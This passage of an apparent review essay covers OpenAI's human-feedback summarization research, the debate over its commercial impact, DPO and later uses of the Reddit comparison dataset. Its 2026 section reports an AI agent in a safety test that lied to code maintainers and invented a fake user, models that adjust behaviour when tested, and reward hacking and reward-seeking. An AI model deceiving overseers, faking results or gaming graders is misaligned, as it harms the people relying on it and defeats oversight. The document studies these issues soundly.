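The rule's apparent fit with the 2020 experiment is probably a coincidence. The logarithm of the experiment's 64,832 comparisons is 11.1, close to the 10 nats that OpenAI later gave as typical for reinforcement learning. But the value of $p$ for Reddit summaries is unknown, and PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, and they leave tests with trained policies and human judges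 to future work.

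## Summaries that are hard to check, and the dispute over what the work achieved

A reader can check a short summary against the original post, but Stiennon and colleagues were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output. They suggested training AI systems to help people judge it.

OpenAI's alignment team kept using summarization to study this problem over the next two years. In 2021 it moved from Reddit posts to whole books, which labelers had no time to read. In 2022 it trained models to point out flaws in summaries.

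### Summarizing a book in pieces

Wu and colleagues chose novels because they expected novels to be especially hard to summarize. A labeler took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. In the total time labelers worked on the project, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

The team instead used a simple form of amplification, the 2018 proposal to split a big question into smaller ones:

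1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens.
2. The model summarizes each passage in up to 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into a new text, and the model summarizes that.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, which two more rounds of summarizing usually reduced to one. The model's input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book, which provided context for the story.

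Every step was the same kind of task, so one model could do them all. The team trained it with a method similar to the one used in 2020. They started with passages from the beginnings of books and moved up a level once the summaries at the level below looked reasonable.

Labelers compared two summaries by checking them only against the text the model had just received. For the final summary of a novel, that text was a few pages of summaries the model had written earlier. A labeler could judge the final summary in minutes without reading the book, but had to assume that the earlier summaries were accurate.

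### Ratings from people who had read the books

The team needed judges who knew the books to test the finished summaries, so it had two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book-review site. These books were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. This was a sensible precaution because GPT-3 did extremely well on a standard set of questions about older books and films without seeing any of the text.

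Each labeler wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Just over 5% of its summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the labelers' own. The model wrote three summaries of each book, so 5% is only about six summaries. (The paper's abstract says that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books, but the results section counts summaries.)

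One of the books was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The model's best summary covers the 2008 election, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. It leaves out Obama's childhood, marriage and early career, which fill much of the best human summary. A model of the same size trained only to imitate labelers did worse. Its best summary introduces someone called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

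The human feedback models clearly beat the ones trained by imitation at 175 billion parameters, while the improvement was smaller at 6 billion. But the human feedback models had also learned from considerably more data. The team's separate experiment on short passages is a fairer test of the two methods because it compared them at equal numbers of labels.

### Mistakes that a labeler couldn't see

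In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Someone judging the summary at the next level up would see only a marriage proposal and have no reason to doubt it.

Another of the 40 books, *In an Instant*, is narrated by Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one model summary, the crash kills her friend Mo, but Mo later watches a wedding. A reader can tell that something is wrong, but not which part. Labelers who knew the book gave the summary a 2.

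The most common and serious problem that labelers reported was that the summaries mixed up characters. The summaries also tended to list events without saying what the story was about, and one summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency. Splitting the book into passages probably contributed to this. If a couple's resentment builds up through small details, each detail may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the resentment never appears in the summary of the whole book.

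The model sometimes filled gaps from memory. When the team gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the villain now had a different name.

Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Labelers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so feedback on the upper levels was less reliable.

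This may help explain a disappointing result. Models trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary that combined them, summarized whole books about as well as models trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team couldn't rule out a bug.

The experiment gave amplification some support, because a skill learned on passages that labelers could check carried over to whole books that they couldn't. But feedback on the upper levels, which splitting the task had made practical, added little. The experiment also tested only part of the proposal, because a fixed program split the task. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks people or models can usefully split.

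Splitting did make errors easier to trace. Someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it down through the lower summaries to the original passage. The team considered letting labelers trace statements this way while judging, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and this would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

### Models that criticize summaries

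Splitting a task gives people less to read. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) instead tried to show people where to look, by training models to write critiques, which are short statements of what is wrong with a summary.

Each summary in this experiment answered a specific question about a text. One text describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. Its last words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game *Minecraft*. When asked about the setting, a model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique of this answer was that it should mention the video game. The models learned to write critiques by imitating examples like this one, without reinforcement learning.

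In the main experiment, labelers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of texts roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the team's best model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from labelers doing their best, and from labelers who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

The hidden flaws were important for the test because a longer list of flaws doesn't prove that anyone judged the summary better. A labeler who sees eight critiques may accept a bad one. The people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaws they had hidden and later checked whether other labelers had found them. They also judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

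| | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries with a reported flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labelers with help found two-thirds more of the hidden flaws than labelers without it, and their critiques were about as likely to be valid. They still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the help didn't save time. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws or missing information, although labelers also found more serious errors.

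Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they were mostly approving the model's words. That is acceptable if recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one, as the researchers assumed. It would be dangerous if the model had learned to write convincing critiques of good summaries, and the researchers warned that labelers might not be able to tell these from valid critiques. Training a model only to imitate people's critiques did little to encourage such misleading ones.

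The researchers also didn't use the assisted judgments to train a better summarizer. They had first tried to help labelers compare summaries, which is the kind of judgment a reward model learns from, but found that harder to work with. They showed that critiques help people notice flaws, which is only the first step toward better feedback.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. Saunders and colleagues had also trained the same models to predict whether a summary contained a flaw, so they could compare this ability with critique writing and see whether the models pointed out everything they could detect.

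They drew two summaries from a model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, they had the model criticize both, asked people how serious the criticisms were, and kept the summary with the milder problem. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's private score reflects information missing from its critiques.

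The first method did pick better summaries, by about the same margin for models of every size, so there was no sign that larger models would close the gap. Among the artificial tasks, the gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but the critiques worked better than the score for adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions.

The researchers took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. Their discussion also suggests a less worrying explanation. A model might lower a summary's score because it recognizes the style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting any particular flaw that it could describe. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case, critiques alone would give people less information than the model had.

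### Was the task too easy to check?

A critic could argue that none of this tested the real problem, and the researchers came close to saying so themselves. Saunders and colleagues listed "lack of difficulty" among their limitations. People needed at most about ten minutes to judge one of the summaries, so help could make little difference. The researchers warned that a good result on an easy task might not be repeated on a harder one.

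The objection is even stronger against the 2020 experiment, where labelers could check everything and the researchers could check the labelers. Its success showed that a model can learn a standard people can apply, but not what the model would learn if people regularly approved wrong answers.

But a task that nobody can check can't show whether a method worked. Researchers need judges who can be fooled and a more reliable way to find out the truth. The book experiment had both, since most of the labelers who gave feedback hadn't read the books and the final judges had. The hidden flaws served the same purpose in 2022. Summarization suits this design because researchers can make the labelers' job harder, by using longer texts or giving them less to read, and still check the summaries against the original text.

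A task that is easy to check still goes wrong if the people judging it don't check, as the 2019 labelers' suspected shortcut also suggests.

The objection therefore seems right about what the 2020 results can show, but it doesn't seem to count against the choice of task. The bigger weakness is that work on harder versions of the task achieved little. The model's book summaries were mostly poor, and labelers with help from critiques still missed 55% of the hidden flaws.

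### Christiano's case for the work

Some people concerned about AI safety had a different complaint, that work on human feedback had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano responded in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends his work from 2017 to 2020.

His main argument is that researchers should solve the basic problem before the advanced ones. Building a working version draws other researchers to the harder problems and shows which worries are justified. He wrote that much of the earlier safety research would be necessary only if learning from people took an impractical amount of feedback, and the experiments showed that it didn't. The work also laid groundwork for debate and similar proposals, which need the same technical ingredients.

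He also argued that the downsides were small. Human feedback wasn't very important to companies' profits at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and other fixes could deal with the most obvious problems. As it became more valuable, other people would have developed it anyway. Avoiding it might even backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a more sudden and dangerous rush. He compared making AI less useful on purpose to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would be more painful and less popular.

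Another complaint was that human feedback hides problems by teaching models not to do anything that looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak judges whose mistakes stronger judges can catch. He thought human feedback would make realistic failures easier to study, particularly those in which a model misleads the people judging it.

He accepted that much of this depends on the general approach being workable. If training AI on people's evaluations can never be made safe, a first step in that direction has little value. He didn't think anyone had shown that such training can't be made safe.

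In the comments under the post, Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and splitting up tasks to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of around 100. Most methods meant to build on human feedback didn't work that well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop the basic method and spent those years on ideas that worked with smaller models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument that the work had little impact.

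The summarization papers fit his account. Wu and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 model and still got mostly weak book summaries. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues believed models had only recently become large enough to write useful critiques on realistic tasks. If the 2020 work was mainly useful for making these later experiments possible, it came somewhat early.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the same comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and Habryka thought that human feedback was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3 and that the technique had removed a barrier to selling language models. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google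 and Microsoft.

He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. Among other companies focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had built its own system for training on human feedback, and many of the same people now worked there.

Christiano instead thought that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He had seen only modest differences between two recent OpenAI models, one trained on supervised examples and the other with human feedback. He expected that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used human feedback or something equally good even without the earlier work.

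Habryka thought the disagreement probably depended on the comparison with imitation. He thought that writing enough good examples would have been much harder, especially examples that taught a chatbot to avoid the kind of offensive remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots. He saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened its users. One outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without human feedback. If that guess was right, the chatbot's behavior would be good evidence for his view, but a rushed launch could also explain it.

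The disagreement shrank when they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT could have let OpenAI delay advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building advanced AI and saw some chance of a much larger effect on competition.

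These estimates are for ChatGPT, and only part of its effect is due to the earlier research. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days. He called all of these figures wild guesses or close to it, and nobody can check them.

### What summarization changes in the argument

Better summaries of Reddit posts were not going to start a race between Google and Microsoft. Research on dialogue, the team's most promising alternative, would have been closer to a commercial chatbot. But choosing summarization probably did little to delay such chatbots, because the same method works for dialogue. Some members of the team began applying the results in OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

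Habryka's objection applies more to how far the team refined the method than to its choice of summarization. The team could have stopped in 2019 with models that copied sentences, which few companies would have wanted. But then safety researchers wouldn't have known whether the method or the labels were at fault. To find out, the team had to build a version that worked well, which was also what a company needed. Using a harmless test task made the experiments safer to run, but the method was just as useful commercially.

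Summarization also provides some of the few measurements relevant to the central disagreement. Human feedback had a large advantage in 2020, which seems to support Habryka's view, but the supervised models had only the Reddit authors' TL;DRs to imitate. In the experiment on book passages, where labelers wrote the summaries, imitation did worse than human feedback only with the larger amount of data.

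So Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well is plausible for a small project but less convincing for a company that can afford a lot of data. These experiments couldn't test how models respond to users who try to provoke them, which was where Habryka expected human feedback to help most, because the summarizers received only ordinary posts and novels.

The choice of task also helps Christiano's case that basic work makes advanced work possible. The book project used many of the labelers from 2020 and most of the training method for a harder version of the same job. It is less clear that the advanced work needed to begin as early as it did.

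### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He told the audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

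Field's Forbes Australia report *'Sock puppets'* (2026) connects the warning to human feedback. Hinton and Christiano described the technique as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as wanting to help. Field writes that AI systems are learning to game this scoring as they become more complex.

Christiano's example came from a safety test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it lied to them and invented another user to argue that the code was acceptable.

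This is strong evidence that an agent may deceive people who stand in the way of its goal. It is less direct evidence about grading, because the maintainers weren't scoring the agent. Christiano made a more relevant remark in another of the lectures. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

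Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes "reward hacking," which is any unintended behavior that earns a high reward, from "reward-seeking," which is reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. The 2020 summarizer that called everyone stubborn was reward hacking. It presumably had no information that a reward model existed, and its summaries were obviously bad.

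A reward-seeking model may be much harder to catch. In one of Meinke's examples, a model considers faking the results of a programming test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Its answer is what the designers wanted, so checking the answer more carefully wouldn't reveal why the model gave it. Critiques of the kind that Saunders and colleagues studied can expose a bad summary, but they can't reveal a bad motive when the output is good.

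Christiano said in the lectures that he now wanted AI companies to slow down immediately, and he named competition as a major obstacle, since each developer can say that someone else will go ahead anyway. Habryka had worried in 2023 that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race and make regulation harder. An estimate in days or weeks leaves out most of that harm. The 2020 research was at most one of many causes of the competition, but this part of Habryka's objection looks stronger in 2026 than it did when he made it.

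Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes the view Christiano gave in an interview published a few days after the lectures. Christiano still expected better graders, and fixes for the ways models exploit them, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution themselves while their abilities were growing rapidly.

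## The Reddit comparisons as a shared benchmark

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries with their 2020 paper, along with the judgments from their evaluations on Reddit posts and news articles. They also released code for running the trained 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, reward model and human feedback model, but not for training new ones.

Each record contains a post, two summaries, the source of each summary, the labeler's choice and any notes the labeler made before seeing the post. In one example, a driver asks about Dutch law after a speeding car hit theirs and pushed it two or three meters across the road. A model trained with PPO turned this into "2-3m damage to my car". The labeler fairly confidently preferred the driver's own TL;DR (8 on the nine-point scale), despite having noted that it left unclear what had happened.

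The release mattered because these judgments had taken thousands of hours to collect. A university group with no labelers could download them, train a model with a new method and compare it with models trained on the same judgments using older methods. Posts and summaries are short, so training takes fairly little compute. Huang and colleagues point out that bad summaries are easier to recognize than bad answers to general instructions.

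Others soon supplied the missing training code. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* explains how to repeat the 2020 steps with trlX, an open-source library from the group CarperAI. CarperAI also shared a supervised model that others could start from.

Many later studies train on about 93,000 comparisons, more than OpenAI used to train its own reward models. The extra comparisons probably come from later batches, which OpenAI collected mainly for evaluation.

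### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, a group at Stanford used one round of ordinary training instead of the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used in 2020.

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy that Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019, now written out in full:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

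Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised baseline, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible summaries of post $x$ add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ exactly would mean scoring every possible summary, so this formula is hard to use directly. But it can be rearranged to give the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

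The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same post, so the $\beta\log Z(x)$ they share cancels. Putting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss, where $y_w$ is the summary the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the other one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

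This is still the loss from 2020, but the scores now come from the policy's own probabilities. Training needs only the policy and an unchanged copy of the baseline, whereas PPO needed four networks. The policy also doesn't have to generate any summaries during training.

Suppose a labeler prefers the man's own TL;DR for the post about the beach date. The policy starts as a copy of the baseline, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance of this choice is 50%. A reward model could raise the chance to 73% by moving its scores 1 point apart. To reach the same 73% with $\beta$ at 0.05, DPO has to make the TL;DR about 500 million times as probable, if the other summary's probability stays the same. The change per token is much smaller, since a 40-token summary gets there if each token becomes about 1.65 times as probable.

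DPO changes the policy more when the policy ranks a pair wrongly than when it ranks the pair correctly. The Stanford group found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

On Reddit posts, the DPO model's summaries won 61% of GPT-4's comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO's won 57%. In direct comparisons between the two models, people chose DPO's summary in 58% of 272 responses. Training the supervised model to imitate only the preferred summaries hardly improved it, so training evidently needed to use the rejected summaries too.

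The PPO model may have been a weak baseline here. People preferred its summaries to the supervised model's only 57% of the time. By the formula behind the reward model, the 2020 win rates imply that OpenAI's larger human feedback model would have beaten even the 13-billion-parameter supervised model about 76% of the time. This comparison is rough because the judges and models differ, but a better-trained PPO model might have matched DPO.

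### Getting PPO to work

Huang and colleagues reproduced the 2020 experiment using a family of models called Pythia. They list 25 details of the data and training, several of which could easily ruin a run without causing an error message.

Programs often use the marker that ends a summary to pad short texts as well, so that all the texts in a batch have equal length. Training ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns when to stop. The reward model also learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. Its scores at earlier positions are almost always negative and don't measure quality, so a summary without an end marker has no valid score.

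Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, can change the token probabilities that PPO compares even when the policy hasn't changed. This also makes the KL penalty unreliable.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each, and used the same learning rate throughout. Larger models did better at every stage, as in 2020. GPT-3.5 chose summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy over the references nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised models', but PPO's still won more often at every length compared.

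Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their policies moved roughly 50 and 85 nats from the baseline and earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred fewer than 20% of their summaries to the references. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing, while the larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. A weak reward model is therefore a likely cause, though two other runs of the same size did not fail this way.

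The study also shows how uneven the released comparisons are. The smallest reward models were right 77% of the time on one batch of test comparisons and 51% on another. Huang and colleagues were surprised that their reward models did well on comparisons with a confidence of 1, because they took 1 to mean very low confidence. But on OpenAI's nine-point scale, labelers chose 1 or 9 when they were sure and a middle value when the choice was close. Consistent with this, the largest reward models were right 80% of the time at 1 and 77% at 9, but only about 58% at 4 and 6.

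### Preferences written by a language model

Lee and colleagues used the same dataset to test whether they needed human choices. They kept OpenAI's pairs of summaries but had PaLM 2, a Google language model, choose between them. They then trained one policy on these choices and another on the human ones.

The labeling model wrote out its reasoning about the two summaries. The researchers then asked it which was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2", so the labels distinguished close choices from clear ones. They repeated this with the summaries swapped and averaged the results, because the order affected the answer. The largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

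The largest version agreed with OpenAI's labelers 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement among people in 2020, but the 78% covers only comparisons where the labeler was confident, while the 2020 figures also include less certain ones. The model was therefore probably a less reliable judge than these figures suggest.

People then ranked summaries from the trained policies:

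| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferences against supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| Human preferences against supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| AI preferences against human preferences | 50% | 47% |

Human and AI labels worked about equally well, and the researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. However, more than half of each policy's lead over the supervised model came from writing longer summaries. Both policies' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the supervised model's.

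The result is more surprising because the reward model trained on AI preferences was less accurate, predicting human choices 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the one trained on human preferences. A reward model can apparently learn a useful standard from many unreliable labels. Labels from the smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with human labelers only 63% of the time, yet a policy trained using them beat the supervised model 68% of the time.

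The researchers couldn't confirm that AI labels made the policy more truthful. They noticed that the policy trained on human preferences sometimes invented plausible details, such as a poster's age, when the policy trained on AI preferences didn't. But when people rated accuracy in a blind test of 70 examples, the difference wasn't significant. The policy trained on AI preferences tended to write run-on sentences and to end summaries with questions the post hadn't asked, such as "How do I get over this?"

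### Was reinforcement learning needed?

The 2020 experiment used a new source of training data, the comparisons, and learned from them with reinforcement learning, which took a lot of compute. Best-of-N had already improved summaries without reinforcement learning, but it needed a lot of compute for every request. DPO improved them through training instead, and people preferred its summaries to those of at least one PPO model. This is good evidence that a model can get much of the benefit of these comparisons without reinforcement learning.

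At least 12,000 of OpenAI's Reddit comparisons include a summary from a policy trained with PPO. When a later researcher trains a model on these comparisons with DPO, the model learns from mistakes that reinforcement learning exposed. DPO's results on this data therefore don't show that OpenAI could have left reinforcement learning out of the whole project. A fair test would start again with only supervised summaries.

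Huang and colleagues also used each DPO model's probabilities to score summaries and compared its choices with those of labelers. At all three sizes, the DPO model agreed with labelers less often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons in the same order. One possible reason is that a reward model can change a score easily through its output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. But the researchers didn't compare the summaries written by their DPO and PPO models, and accuracy at ranking is a poor guide to how well a policy writes.

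Lee and colleagues kept reinforcement learning but removed the separate reward model. Instead, a small version of PaLM 2 rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy that used a reward model trained on the same small model's choices. This suggests that direct feedback on a policy's latest summaries is useful. DPO on a fixed dataset can't provide that feedback.

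More recent results don't settle the question. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports these win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 48.5% |
| PPO | 57.3% |
| Best-of-N | 58.3% |
| DPO | 61.2% |
| Value gradient flow | 68.1% |

DPO beats PPO again, but value gradient flow, a newer reinforcement learning method, beats both. DPO and value gradient flow each came out ahead in the paper that introduced it, and a method's inventors usually have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals.

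Reinforcement learning seems to have been one workable way to use the comparisons and, in 2020, to have helped produce better ones. DPO's main advantage is practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training much simpler and more stable, which matters a lot to a small group that can't afford several failed PPO runs.

### When language models became the judges

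Groups without labelers could train on the released comparisons, but they still needed a way to evaluate new summaries. Most of them now ask a language model to choose between their model's summary and the Reddit author's.

The Stanford group compared GPT-4's judgments with people's before relying on it. The table shows how often each judge chose a system's summary over one from PPO at its best setting. In the simple prompt, the group asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important information; in the concise prompt, the group also told it to value brevity.

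| System compared with PPO | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised model | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random wording | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 would have rated PPO above DPO. GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the concise prompt for their main results. With both prompts, GPT-4 also rated the supervised model much lower than people did.

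Measuring how often a judge agrees with people, the usual check, would have missed this. On individual pairs of summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people more often with the simple prompt, even though it picked the wrong winner overall. Mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs when they go in both directions, but not when the judge consistently prefers one system's style.

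Scores from different papers also don't form a single ranking. All the policies below used reinforcement learning and OpenAI's comparisons. Each score is the share of a policy's summaries preferred to the Reddit authors' TL;DRs.

| Study | Parameters | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | OpenAI's labelers | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues | Not given | Google's evaluators | 80% |
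| *Direct Preference Optimization* | 6 billion | GPT-4 | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9 billion | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 8 billion | GPT-5-nano | 44% |

The range from 44% to 80% reflects differences in judges, prompts, starting models and training quality, so the table can't show whether the Stanford group's PPO model, at 57%, wrote worse summaries than OpenAI's, at 70%. It can also be unclear what a model's summaries were compared with. In the value gradient flow paper, the table labels the win rates as being against the reference summaries, but according to the text, GPT-4 compared each trained model with its starting model.

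A researcher can partly avoid this problem by using the new judge to evaluate an old model's summaries, as Huang and colleagues did with OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI's labelers had preferred that model's summaries to the references 61% of the time. If every paper reported how often its own judge preferred them, readers could at least see whether the judge did so more often than the labelers did in 2020.

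### The benchmark in 2026

OpenAI has archived its code and plans no updates, but researchers still use the comparisons regularly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tests a new kind of reward model by having a policy write a million summaries of at most 50 tokens each, almost the same numbers as OpenAI used in 2020. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses Reddit summaries, dialogue and programming to test a new way to limit how far a policy moves, and uses news articles to test transfer. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes the comparisons among several datasets in its work on artificial preference data that protects the privacy of the people in the original data.

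The task can still separate methods, at least on small models, as the 20-point range in the value gradient flow results shows. But these experiments mostly rely on models that were already old by 2026, such as Pythia and Llama 2. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 just to imitate a larger model's summaries, it reached 96% on Reddit, which leaves a better method almost no room to show an improvement. Researchers could compare systems directly or replace the TL;DRs with careful human summaries, but the results would be harder to compare with earlier ones.

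Researchers now study the noise in the labels itself. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reverses 20%, 30% or 40% of the choices at random to test a version of DPO designed to cope with labeling mistakes. The original labels were already noisy, since two labelers agreed only about 72% of the time. Reversing 40% of one labeler's choices would lower that agreement to about 54%, barely better than chance. The test is severe but artificial, because real labelers disagree mostly about close pairs, while random reversals affect easy and difficult comparisons equally often.

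The reward for length is harder to remove. In the released training data, the median preferred summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30, so the labelers' preference for longer summaries looks slight. Training can turn it into a much larger difference, as it did for Lee and colleagues, and a judge that also favors long summaries will then count the extra length as progress. The subject matter is also narrow, with more than half of the posts in OpenAI's filtered dataset coming from one relationship forum. A method that does well on them may not summarize other subjects as well.

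Recent work also raises doubts about whether the human comparisons reward accuracy enough. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that training on them lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary, by 1.2, 8.1 and 11.8 points in three tests. The model that lost 8.1 points gained 4.2 when it was trained instead on preferences derived from automatic accuracy measures.

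This seems to conflict with the 2020 evaluation, in which labelers rated the human feedback models as more accurate than the supervised baselines. The difference may arise partly because an automatic measure favors a method trained on similar measures. The models were also different, and OpenAI had put far more work into its training. But labelers in 2020 cared a great deal about coverage, and fitting more of a post into 48 tokens gives a model more chances to get something wrong.
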